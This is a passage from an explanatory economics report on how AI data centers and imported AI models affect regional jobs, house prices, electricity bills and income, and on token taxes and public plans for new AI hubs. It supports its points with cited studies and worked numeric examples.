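Hicks also suspects that some of the job growth in data processing comes from reclassifying existing jobs. Since 2010, the United States has gained 256,000 jobs in data processing and hosting and lost 294,000 in wired telecommunications, and some of these may be the same people at the same companies. This explanation fits Bahar and Wright's results less well, because they found growth in both industries.

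| Study | What counts as the change | Period | Comparison | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | A county's first data center | Before and after opening | Similar counties without one | +0.9% in the first three years, about +3.5% in the long run |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May version | Growth in data center revenue | 1995 to 2020 | Counties with less predicted growth | +3.9% when revenue is 2.7 times as high; +2.6%, not significant, within states |
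| Bahar and Wright, revised | A labor market's first large data center | 2003 to 2024 | Places with canceled projects | Roughly 100 to 200 jobs |
| Hicks | Each opening in Texas | 2000 to 2024 | Texas counties without new data centers | No net gain in the information sector; about 195 building jobs |

### Why the estimates differ

The median host county in Bahar and Wright's draft had roughly 100,000 private-sector jobs. In a county of that size, Yue and Zeng's 3.5% would be 3,500 jobs, about 20 times Bahar and Wright's revised figure. Ordinary spending by a data center's staff can't explain that many. Bahar and Wright cite an estimate that each new high-tech job supports about 2.5 others in local services, so a data center with a staff of 100 would account for 350 jobs, including its own.

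Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. About half of the host counties in Bahar and Wright's draft had at least two large data centers, and construction was often still under way years after the first one opened. Yue and Zeng's long-run figure includes everything that followed the first opening, and they found larger gains in counties that attracted several data centers within five years. The 100 to 200 jobs in Bahar and Wright's draft appear to be mainly in data processing and telecommunications, so they may leave out restaurants, shops and some construction.

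Places that developers chose are a better comparison for a county with a data center than similar counties without one. A single data center therefore probably adds a few hundred permanent jobs, and the rest of the county's job growth would probably have happened anyway. A county would need a cluster of data centers to gain thousands of jobs.

Bahar and Wright found that both hyperscale and colocation data centers raised employment in data processing, but only hyperscale ones raised it in telecommunications. They explain that a hyperscale campus needs high-capacity fiber connections and network operations centers nearby, while a colocation center's tenants may have no staff in the area.

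### Why rural counties gain less

Yue and Zeng found almost all of the gains in metro areas. Employment rose about 4.1% and wages 5.5% in metro counties, while effects on jobs and pay in less populous counties were negligible. According to *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, a Georgia Tech article on the study, the number of businesses did not measurably grow in those less populous counties either. Unemployment there fell slightly.

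Metro areas already have the contractors, engineers and equipment suppliers a data center needs, but a rural county often has to bring them in, and they take most of their pay home. Facilities in rural areas often have fewer than 100 permanent staff, too few to support new restaurants or a second electrical contractor. The work is also specialized. "They're not hiring the local electricians to run them," Wright told Straight Arrow.

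Suppose a campus spends $30 million a year on staff and contractors. In a metro county, perhaps 80% of that goes to local people and firms, who spend 40% of it in the county, as does each later recipient. The county's total income rises by $24 million ÷ (1 − 0.4), or $40 million. In a rural county with shares of 30% and 15%, the increase is $9 million ÷ (1 − 0.15), or about $10.6 million. The same campus adds nearly four times as much income in the metro county. These shares are invented, but they show how differences at each step multiply.

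Yue and Zeng conclude that a host community's level of development matters more than the size of the project. This is the agglomeration effect that concentrates AI firms, on a smaller scale. It also resembles the finding by Forman and colleagues that advanced internet use raised wages mainly in counties that were already large and rich.

Small effects are harder to detect in rural counties, where one factory closure can outweigh a hundred new jobs, so the true effect may be above zero. In their May draft, Bahar and Wright found larger percentage gains in counties with less employment, but they have since revised that draft's job estimates. A hundred well-paid jobs could matter a great deal to a county with 3,000 workers if the people who fill them live there.

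### House prices

Bahar and Wright found that home prices rose 2% to 5% after the first large data center opened. Alvarez and colleagues report a larger increase in the May version of their paper. For each unit of log revenue, house prices in 2020 were higher by 17.7% of their 1995 level. Prices had roughly doubled on average, so a home was about 8% more expensive than it would otherwise have been.

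Homeowners gain from higher home prices, but tenants and first-time buyers lose. If rents rise by 3.5% along with home prices, a tenant who spends 30% of her income on rent loses about 1% of her income. Bahar and Wright found no wage increase to offset this loss.

Homes near data centers in northern Virginia tend to sell for more, according to a George Mason University analysis that Straight Arrow describes, but the roads and employers that attracted the data centers may be the reason. Noise and years of construction can lower the value of nearby homes.

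### Electricity bills

A large new customer can raise or lower everyone else's electricity price. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has $100 million in fixed costs, such as power lines. Customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for fixed costs and 4 cents for fuel, or 14 cents in total. A data center then adds 500 million kilowatt-hours of demand, which forces the utility to run more expensive generators and raises the fuel cost to 5 cents.

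If the utility has enough spare lines and power plants, its fixed costs are spread over 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours and fall to 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the price drops to 11.7 cents. If it has to spend another $80 million a year on new plants and lines, fixed costs are 12 cents and the price rises to 17 cents.

Studies of the past decade find evidence that data centers can both raise and lower electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. To isolate the causal effect, they predicted data center growth from the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. This predictor is fairly weak by the usual statistical standards, but a test designed for weak predictors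 still rejects an increase in prices.

Yue and Zeng found that retail electricity prices rose by about 5% after a data center opened. They could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they consider it less certain than their other results. Rutgers (2026) compared ZIP codes that had data centers with places that had similar electricity bills beforehand. Bills rose by about $0.90 a month more in the ZIP codes with data centers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

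County data are poorly suited to measuring how a data center affects electricity rates because many utilities charge the same rates across several counties. If a data center raises rates both in its own county and in the one next door, comparing the two shows no effect. This may be why the electricity effect in the study by Alvarez and colleagues disappeared when they compared counties only within the same state. Shared rates also mean that neighboring counties can pay higher bills without getting any of the jobs.

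Wholesale electricity prices, which utilities pay to power producers, respond faster than household bills. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled the electricity market hour by hour with and without data centers. They estimate that existing data centers raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide, and by much more around the main data center corridors.

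Electricity costs more where local lines can't carry enough cheap power, and the difference is called a congestion charge. A University of Southern California study found that this charge rose by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in the year after an area's first data center came online, according to Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. A household that uses 1 megawatt-hour a month would pay $2.30 more each month if its utility passed on the full increase.

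### What older data say about today's sites

Most of this evidence comes from data centers built before the AI boom. The main estimates by Alvarez and colleagues end in 2020. Bahar and Wright's data run to 2024, so a full decade of results exists only for data centers that opened by 2014. These facilities mainly stored files, ran company software and streamed video.

The data center capacity now planned far exceeds what was built in the past decade. According to Watten and colleagues, the United States added 21.3 gigawatts in the ten years to 2024. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, count 371 announced projects in Texas alone, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, though developers may never build some of them.

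The estimates of permanent jobs are probably still a reasonable guide. The mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000, expects data centers to bring 150 to 200 jobs, according to Straight Arrow. Hicks found that early data centers in Texas raised employment more than later ones. This may be because installation now takes less labor, but he had fewer years of data on the later ones.

Construction could matter more than it did in the past, because a campus that takes thousands of workers several years to build would be a major employer in a small county. But the boom would end, and a county that adds housing and classrooms for the builders' families could have trouble filling them afterward. In the May version of the paper by Alvarez and colleagues, the effect on construction jobs was 0.600 for the period to 2005 and 0.071 for the period to 2020.

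Past electricity prices are the least reliable guide to what a new data center will change. Watten and colleagues explain that new demand lowers prices as long as utilities can freely add capacity, but caution that supply constraints could reverse their result. There are signs that this has begun. In the grid region that serves 65 million people in and around the mid-Atlantic states, power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, according to Bahar and Wright. The data centers' share comes to about $125 for each person served. Nationally, electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and outpaced it in 2025, though *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review, attributes this to several regional causes, not growing demand alone.

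Kay and colleagues project that wholesale prices could rise about 20% by 2028 if developers build a moderate share of the proposed data centers, and about 50% if they build most of them and use them heavily. Prices rise faster than demand because each additional generator that grid operators call on tends to cost more to run than the last.

For Texas, Zhou and colleagues estimate that the announced projects would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs, or about $16 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase, and new transmission lines for the rest. The increase would be 0.92 cents if companies could build new gas plants near the data centers, and 1.87 cents if data centers did not have to share the cost of transmission.

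## How AI profits leave regions that own no models or compute

A county that hosts a large data center gets construction work, tax payments and a few permanent jobs from the AI industry. Most places have no such data center and are only customers of the industry. When a firm in one of these places rents a model to do work that local people used to do, some of the money it spent on wages goes to the model's supplier instead. The supplier spends part of that money on computing, power and research, and the rest is profit for its shareholders, few of whom live nearby.

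The firm would switch only if it saved money. The region may still lose, because the firm has no reason to count the wages its former staff can no longer earn.

### A worked account

Suppose an accounting firm pays its bookkeepers $10 million a year. It replaces them with a model it rents for $6 million a year, and the bookkeepers find other jobs in the region that pay $5 million a year in total. All of the firm's owners live in the region.

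| Residents' income, millions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers' pay | 10 | 5 |
| Extra profit for the firm's owners | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** |

The region loses $1 million a year, although the firm is $4 million better off. There is a shorter way to reach the same answer. The firm keeps everything that it saves on wages except the fee, so the change in the region's income is:

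displaced workers' new wages − fee = 5 − 6 = −1

The region therefore gains only if the displaced workers earn more in their new jobs than the firm pays for the model. Huang's study of local labor markets assumed that AI saves 27% of the cost of the work it does. At that rate, the firm pays $7.3 million for the model for every $10 million of wages it replaces, and the workers would have to earn more than 73% of their old pay. If the fee were a tenth of the wages, the region would gain from almost any new jobs they found.

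The region's loss also depends on who owns the accounting firm. If a chain in another state owns it, the $4 million saving leaves as well, and the region loses the full $5 million cut from wages. If competition forces the firm to lower its prices, the saving goes to its clients and stays in the region only if they are local.

The example is deliberately unfavorable because it assumes AI replaces the staff completely. In the Census Bureau's spring survey, nearly all firms that used AI said it had not changed their employment. When AI helps existing staff do more, the region gains if the extra output is worth more than the fee.

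Residents can also recover part of the fee by owning part of the supplier. Suppose half of the $6 million is profit. If the supplier had no other customers, residents would have to own a third of it to receive $1 million and break even.

Real suppliers have many customers, and shareholders profit from all of them. If a hundred regions each paid $6 million, the supplier's profit would be $300 million, and this region would need only a third of 1% of the shares to break even. If its residents owned 1%, matching the region's share of the supplier's sales, they would receive $3 million, and the region would be $2 million ahead. The bookkeepers would still be $5 million worse off unless they were among the shareholders.

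### AI as an imported input

Economists can analyze a rented model much as they analyze imported oil. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) do this in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* for a small country that buys all its AI from abroad.

In the simple version of the model, the country has two industries, one of which uses AI, and both sell at fixed world prices. Cheaper AI always raises national income in this version. For a small price cut, the gain is roughly the amount of AI the country buys multiplied by the fall in price. A country that buys 10 million hours of AI work gains about $20 million when the price falls by $2 an hour. One group of workers, skilled or unskilled, gains and the other loses, depending on which group the AI-using industry relies on more.

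In the main version, both industries now sell only at home. One, which might be care work, uses no AI. The other has many competing firms, and a firm that adopts AI no longer needs any unskilled staff. The displaced workers all move into the first industry, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, so unskilled wages fall. The foreign supplier charges each firm a fixed access fee plus a usage fee for each unit the firm produces.

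Athey and Scott Morton show that the country's real income changes by the product of three ratios:

real income with AI ÷ real income without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new national income ÷ old national income)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, F is the fixed cost each firm already paid at home, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. The first ratio is the gain from cheaper production, the second is the loss of variety when the access fee keeps some firms from opening, and the third is the change in income after the fees go abroad.

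Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 3, AI cuts unit costs by 20%, and the access fee is a quarter of F. The first ratio is then 1.118 and the second is 0.946, and multiplying them gives a gain of 5.7%. The country is worse off if displacement and fees lower its income by more than about 5.4%.

A monopoly supplier has reason to push the country toward that point. It can usually raise its fees until a firm is almost indifferent between renting AI and hiring people. But as displaced workers' wages fall, hiring them becomes cheaper, so the supplier has to charge less to keep its customers. If the government caps the usage fee, the supplier raises the access fee, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both.

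In this model, adoption of labor-saving machinery is all or nothing, so a modest increase in the fee doesn't protect workers from being replaced, as a higher price normally would. The machines stay in place, and the displaced workers also have to pay more for the products.

The loss depends on four assumptions:

- **AI profits leave the country and don't return.** A region whose residents own AI shares gets some of them back.
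- **The industry that uses AI sells only at home.** If it could export, it could expand and hire. Athey and Scott Morton caution that if firms everywhere adopt AI, export prices may fall.
- **AI replaces all unskilled work in the industry.** If some tasks remained, growing firms would need more people to do them.
- **One supplier sets the price.** If the usage fee is low and there is no access fee, the country gains under fairly mild conditions, though unskilled workers' real wages typically still fall.

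A US metro area only partly meets the second assumption, because its restaurants and clinics sell locally but its factories and software firms sell nationwide.

### Paying for imported AI with exports

*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models three groups of industries. Some can sell abroad, some serve only local customers, as a neighborhood accounting firm does, and some, including personal care, use no AI. Foreign AI agents can take over tasks in the first two groups.

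If the country does not borrow, its exports have to pay for everything it imports, including AI. Its income is then:

income = (1 − fee share in export industries) × output of export industries ÷ (spending share of tradable goods + spending share of local services × fee share in local services)

In 2014, Brazilian households spent about 36% of their budget on tradables, which are goods that a country can sell abroad, and 35% on local services that AI could partly perform. If AI fees rise from nothing to 10% of revenue in local services, the formula's denominator, the share of spending that goes to tradables and AI fees, rises from 0.36 to 0.395. Income then falls by about 9% if the export industries produce no more than before.

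Export industries also pay AI fees abroad, but cheaper production lets them sell more. Suppose AI took over a quarter of the tasks in both tradable and non-tradable industries. By Levy Yeyati's formula, tradable output would then have to grow about 31% in Brazil and about 16% in Mexico to keep national income unchanged.

Levy Yeyati also calculates what share of the saving the supplier can keep before further AI use lowers the country's value added at constant prices, which is roughly the quantity of goods and services it produces minus what it pays for AI. Above the share shown in the table, AI use lowers value added however cheap the model is to run.

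| Country | Local services | Export industries |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | about 15% | about 66% |
| Mexico | about 17% | about 45% |

These results apply when wages are already at the lowest level people will accept before they stop working. Levy Yeyati finds that cost-saving AI raises value added under full employment. Optimists and pessimists about imported AI therefore disagree largely about whether displaced workers will find other jobs, which was also the main question in the bookkeepers' case.

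Residents can also consume more while earning less, because AI makes local services cheaper. The country figures come from accounts that predate generative AI, and Levy Yeyati has no data on how suppliers and customers divide the savings. The thresholds mark where losses would begin, but he does not estimate which side of them Brazil or Mexico is on today.

In his model, the supplier and the customer split the saving according to their bargaining strength:

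fee = s × cost of local staff + (1 − s) × supplier's running cost

The share s is the supplier's part of the saving. If the accounting firm's staff cost $10 million, the model costs $2 million to run, and the firm and the supplier split the $8 million saving evenly, the fee is $6 million. That 50% share is far above the 15% threshold for Brazilian local services.

The fee may rise when the contract ends. Once the bookkeepers have left the trade, rebuilding the team might cost $14 million a year. An even split would then set the fee at $8 million, and the region's annual loss would grow from $1 million to $3 million. No single firm can prevent this, because all firms hire from the same local pool of experienced workers and each has little effect on it. Athey and Scott Morton raise the same risk and add that a hostile trading partner could gain control of the supplier.

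A rival supplier would remove most of this danger. If the accounting firm could switch to another model for $3 million, including the cost of moving, its current supplier could not charge more than that. The region would then gain $2 million a year. Levy Yeyati notes that anyone who predicts such price increases has to show that customers lack alternatives.

### Who owns AI shares

Anyone with savings can buy shares in listed companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. American households held a record 33% of their wealth in stocks at the end of 2025, up from about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

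A few households own most of this stock. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US estimates of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for public stock. The coefficient would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the stock in equal amounts.

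Growiec and colleagues report that ownership of technology startups is even more concentrated. Founders, employees and venture funds own much of the leading private AI companies, most of which are in the Bay Area. Pension funds and universities elsewhere invest in venture funds, so some of the gains reach other states, but founders and employees mostly live near their companies' offices. California's billionaires hold about $2.3 trillion, according to Kiowa County Press' *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*, though much of that wealth comes from older technology companies and other industries.

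Living near the owners of AI capital doesn't make a household rich. The top 10% of households hold 71% of the Bay Area's wealth and the bottom half holds 1%, according to Quartz (2026). Local governments there have also found the gains hard to tax. In 2019, San Francisco considered raising its tax on stock-based pay from 0.38% to 1.5%, which might have brought in $50 million to $150 million, but shelved the plan.

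These figures describe owners by wealth or by home state and don't separate AI shares from other stock, but they allow a rough test of the worked example. The accounting firm's region breaks even if its residents' share of the supplier's stock is a third of the region's share of the supplier's sales. A state with typical shareholdings may reach that level for a listed company. A poor rural region probably falls short, and a region where hardly anyone works for a startup falls short for private companies. In all of these places, the dividends go mainly to the richest households. A government that wants other households to benefit would have to tax the gains or hold shares for its residents.

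### Whether the profits will last

Ownership of AI would matter less if competition or technical progress removed the profit. Song (2026) examines this possibility for compute in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, comparing two reasons why compute might be scarce enough to earn an economic rent.

In one case, there is a fixed stock of machines, but better technology gets more out of each one:

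output = A × K^η × Z^(1 − η)

A is the level of technology, K is the stock of compute, Z is everything else used in production, and η is the weight of compute. If customers want a fixed amount of output, producers need less Z as technology improves. The rent on compute also falls, because it equals η ÷ (1 − η) times Z. When η is one half, doubling A cuts the rent by three quarters. In Song's simulation, the rent falls from 64 to almost zero.

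In the other case, demand exceeds a hard limit on how much the machines can produce. Customers bid against one another for the available capacity, so the rent persists even if every other cost disappears. In the simulation, the rent rises from 446 to 607. These numbers have no units, and Song chose them to illustrate the theory.

Song concludes that owning compute affects people's long-run access to scarce goods, such as well-located land, only if capacity remains tight. In the simulation with tight capacity, an extra percentage point of compute ownership raises a person's share of these goods by 0.3 points. In the simulation with a fixed stock, it has almost no effect.

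The claim is too strong for today's market because Song assumes that companies compete until price equals cost. He acknowledges that a company with market power can charge more. He also notes that ownership can bring control. A country that owns its data centers can decide who uses them even if they earn no rent.

Growiec and colleagues predict nearly the opposite for compute. In a future where AI can do every economically valuable task, they expect physical capital such as chips and robots to limit growth and receive almost all income. The predictions differ because better technology lets the same machines do ever more work in Song's fixed-stock case, whereas Growiec and colleagues assume that software is of little use without more hardware to run on. They also expect AI software's share of income to shrink toward zero in the long run, possibly after a large temporary rise. If they are right,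 shares in a model developer could earn high profits for some years and then much less than shares in hardware owners.

AI profits are already mostly in hardware and cloud services. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia profit from selling AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. An accounting firm that rents a model from an unprofitable lab still sends money out of its region, and some of that money becomes profit for the lab's suppliers. Growiec and colleagues suspect that AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow quickly. If so, investors are paying part of the region's bill, and fees could rise once they want a return.

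### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The best of them are some months behind the best closed models, but they may be good enough for bookkeeping.

Any company with suitable chips can sell access to an open-weight model, and competition among these companies pushes the price toward the cost of the computing. If the accounting firm could rent such a model for $3 million instead of $6 million, the region would be $2 million better off than before it used AI. The region would also benefit if the firm used the option of switching to an open model to negotiate a lower fee with its existing supplier. Athey and Scott Morton mention open models as a check on market power for this reason.

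Prices have fallen. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. According to Stanford University's AI Index, cited by Levy Yeyati, the price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) also reports falling prices and some competition from specialized companies in large language models, but identifies serious risks to competition elsewhere in the AI industry.

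A lower price per token may not lower a customer's bill. In Levy Yeyati's example, the price fell by a factor of about 286, so a customer who used 1,000 times as many tokens would pay more than before. Firms may also keep paying for the newest closed model if it can do work that open models can't. As AI gets cheaper, replacing more jobs becomes worthwhile, so the wages displaced workers earn in their next jobs matter more.

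A region that uses an open-weight model does not pay the developer's profit, but it still has to pay for computing. It can buy its own machines, in which case most of the money goes to a chipmaker, or rent them from a cloud company. Either way, the saving is largest for countries and firms that could not have bargained with the developer.

### US states and other countries

A US state that loses income to an AI supplier shares a federal budget with the supplier's home state. If the federal government taxes all income at 20%, the bookkeepers, who earn $5 million less, pay $1 million less in tax, while the firm's owners pay $0.8 million more. If federal benefits also replace a fifth of the lost wages, the region receives another $1 million. The region then gains $0.2 million instead of losing $1 million, and taxpayers in the rest of the country cover the $1.2 million difference.

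This protection works best when the damage is local. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, Ramzanali reports, so revenue would fall if AI replaced workers everywhere. Taxes on the AI industry's profits would currently make up little of the shortfall. The unprofitable labs pay no federal corporate income tax, and Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta paid effective rates between 1.4% and 7.9%, against the standard 21%.

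Most countries have no such partner. The supplier pays its taxes elsewhere, if at all, and displaced workers can't simply move to San Francisco. Growiec and colleagues capture the difference in a formula for the income of a country's residents. Before taxes and benefits, it is:

residents' income = wages + residents' share of capital income + residents' share of AI income

Suppose a country produces 100, made up of 60 in wages, 30 in income from buildings and machines that residents own, and 10 in AI income, of which foreigners receive 90%. Residents earn 91. If wages fall to 50 and AI income triples to 30, the country produces 110, or 10% more, but its residents earn 83, or about 9% less. This calculation leaves out what residents earn on shares they own abroad, which is the main way they could share in the AI supplier's profit.

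Poorer countries face additional risks from informal work and foreign debt. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a Latin American economy in which formal companies import AI and workers can move into informal jobs, which usually lack contracts and social insurance. Each extra informal worker adds less output than the last, so displaced workers may recover little of their old pay. The country also borrows abroad at an interest rate that depends on its debts, so a technology shock can do more damage by raising the cost of credit.

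Many developing countries grew by selling the work of people paid less than workers in rich countries. If a model can answer calls in Ohio for less than a call center in Manila charges, that advantage disappears. Athey and Scott Morton say call-center outsourcing may shrink. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), as cited by Levy Yeyati, examined how automation can worsen developing countries' international position. These countries could lose export income while paying for imported AI.

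### Compute North and Compute South

Compute is spread far less evenly among countries than AI use is. The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025, and China had about 15%, according to *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025). All other countries shared the remaining 10% or so.

A census of the AI chips that public cloud companies rent out led researchers to sort countries into three groups, which *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes:

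| Group | What its cloud computing can support |
|---|---|
| Compute North | Developing AI models |
| Compute South | Mainly running models that already exist |
| Compute Desert | No meaningful AI work |

The leading model developers are also based in a few countries. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists American and Chinese companies at the frontier, with Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates behind them.

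Many governments want data centers at home for this reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research that distinguishes three levels of control over compute: the country where the data center stands, the nationality of the company that runs it, and the nationality of the chipmaker. A country can host a data center whose operator and chipmaker are both foreign. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google run or plan cloud facilities in Indonesia, and all three run them in India, Singapore and South Korea.

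A foreign company's data center gives the host country some control. The country's courts and police can reach the building, and its hospitals and banks can keep their data within its borders. Some AI suppliers already let customers choose where their data is handled. Anthropic has a setting that restricts processing to the United States, and OpenAI and Google offer a choice of regions.

The data center has much less effect on profits. If the accounting firm's supplier ran its model at a site in the region, perhaps $0.5 million of the $6 million fee would pay for local electricity and staff. The region's loss would shrink from $1 million to $0.5 million. The rest of the fee would still go to the model developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker.

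A government that owns the machines can also keep the cloud company's profit, but it takes on the costs. Nvidia's DGX H100, a standard server with eight AI chips, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). A cluster of 1,024 chips needs 1.31 megawatts for the computers alone. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to about 1.6 megawatts in an efficient new building and 2.4 megawatts in an ordinary one in a hot climate. Evaporative cooling in a hot climate uses 1.8 to 3 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, or roughly 57,000 to 94,000 liters a day for this cluster.

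A cluster far smaller than a hyperscale campus could run open-weight models for a government or a university. A country that owned one would still buy its chips abroad, but it would keep whatever rent the machines earned and the bargaining power that comes from having an alternative.

### Taxing AI where people use it

A government can also try to recover part of the fee with a tax. Corporate income tax is poorly suited to this because AI companies, like other multinationals, can record their profits in low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, which suppliers would pay on each sale to the government where the customer is. Countries in the Compute South would then collect revenue even though the model runs elsewhere.

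The benefit to the region depends on who bears the tax. Under Levy Yeyati's bargaining formula, a 10% tax lowers the supplier's price to the accounting firm from $6 million to about $5.55 million, and the government collects $0.55 million. The firm pays $6.1 million in total, only slightly more than before. The region sends $0.45 million less away, so its loss shrinks from $1 million to about $0.55 million.

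That works only because the supplier has profit to give up. If competition had already pushed the fee down to the $2 million running cost, the supplier could not cut its price, and local customers would pay the whole tax. A single US state would probably collect little from a supplier that charges the same price nationwide, since the supplier has no reason to lower it for one state. A large country can bargain harder, though Irwin and colleagues worry that the governments of AI superpowers would block such taxes.

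Irwin and colleagues' proposal would raise nothing from the accounting firm, because it would tax only final consumers. It would exempt business use because taxing businesses' inputs distorts how they produce. But displacement happens in businesses, and much of the money that leaves a region is business spending. A government that wants to tax that spending would have to accept some distortion.

Tokens are also difficult to tax. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies by model and language, so a flat tax per token would cost speakers of some languages more. Irwin and colleagues want different rates for different model families, and they want cloud companies to check the token counts that AI companies report. In much of the Compute South, those cloud companies are foreign too. When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers, there is no sale to tax, which Irwin and colleagues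 list as a problem for further research.

Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to reduce inequality in the short run if the government hands out the revenue equally. In the long run, they expect the tax to matter less as AI software's share of income shrinks, and they favor taxing capital or distributing its ownership broadly.

In the United States, most attention is on Congress. One House bill would put an excise tax on tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that would use taxes on technology companies to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Other proposals would tax the energy that data centers use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence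 becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

For a region without AI firms, the rules for spending the revenue from a federal token tax could matter more than the tax itself. The tax would collect money from AI users in both Toledo and San Francisco. Toledo would gain more than it paid if Congress sent the money to places that had lost jobs, but it could end up paying for other regions if Congress divided the money differently.

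## Whether public investment can create new AI centers

Congress could also use revenue from an AI tax to create AI employers in places that lack them. The best-known American plan for this, *The Case for Growth Centers* (Atkinson, Muro and Whiton, 2019), predates ChatGPT. It proposed that the federal government choose eight to ten metro areas far from the existing tech hubs and support them heavily for ten years. Two Washington think tanks, Brookings and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published the plan.

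Atkinson and colleagues proposed giving selected metro areas up to $700 million a year each for research, plus money for training, tax and regulatory benefits, and help with business finance and infrastructure. Supporting ten metro areas would cost about $100 billion over a decade, or $1 billion a year each. Metro areas would compete for selection, and the researchers found 35 plausible candidates, many of them around the Great Lakes, in the Upper South and in the mountain West. They argued that the industry would keep concentrating without intervention. Five metro areas accounted for more than 90% of job growth in the 13 most research-intensive industries from 2005 to 2017.

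Brookings later applied the idea to AI in *Building AI cities* (Muro, Jacobs and Liu, 2023), which called for more public research outside the hubs, shared computing and data, training, and support for local AI businesses.

### Why the plan picks so few places

Creating an AI center with public investment depends on critical mass, the size above which a cluster keeps growing without help. Suppose 10% of a metro area's AI specialists leave each year, while newcomers add 2% for every thousand specialists already there, because a larger job market makes moving less risky. With 2,000 specialists, arrivals are 4% a year and the cluster shrinks. At 5,000, arrivals and departures balance. At 6,000, arrivals are 12% and the cluster grows.

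Suppose the government can afford to bring 40,000 specialists to metro areas that have 2,000 each. If it raised 20 of these areas to 4,000 each, all of them would shrink once the money ran out, but if it raised ten to 6,000 each, all of them would keep growing. This is why Mark Muro, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *Kick-starting tech hubs beyond the usual-suspect cities* (2019) that the plan was not an attempt to "put 300 troubled places on a Silicon Valley pathway."

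These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether AI has a threshold or where it would be. Atkinson and colleagues show that output per worker in the research-intensive industries was about $371,000 in the 20 largest innovation metros in 2017, and between $246,000 and $264,000 in each group of smaller metros. That jump could mark a threshold, but it could also reflect the profits of a few companies such as Apple and Google.

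### Counties that won a large plant

Attracting one big employer is a smaller version of the same bet. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the magazine *Site Selection* reported where companies had decided to build large plants and which finalists they had turned down. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) used these reports to compare 47 winning counties with 73 runners-up. It measured the total factor productivity of factories that were already there, which is how much a factory produces from given amounts of labor, equipment and materials.

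Productivity had followed similar trends in the winning and runner-up counties for seven years before the new plant opened. Five years after the opening, it was 12% higher in the winning counties. The existing factories there produced about $430 million a year more from the same inputs, nearly as much as the new plant produced.

The average hides a wide spread. The economists could report separate estimates for 45 of the openings:

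| Effect on existing factories' productivity | Openings |
|---|---|
| Positive and statistically significant | 13 |
| Positive but not significant | 14 |
| Negative but not significant | 9 |
| Negative and statistically significant | 9 |

The 12% gain is also surprisingly large. A new plant's output was about 9% of its county's total output before it opened. Moretti's elasticity for inventors, 0.066, would predict a gain of only about 0.6% from that much growth. Inventors and factories may differ, but some of the 12% may come from other advantages of the winning counties.

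Gains were largest where workers could move easily between the new plant and nearby factories. In a simpler version of the estimate, existing factories in the same broad industry as the new plant gained 17%, and those in other industries gained about 3%. Buying from or selling to the new plant made little difference. Labor costs rose across the county, so factories in unrelated industries could end up less profitable.

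An AI laboratory would probably help a metro area that already has software firms more than one that has none. A data center employs too few people to have much of this effect.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

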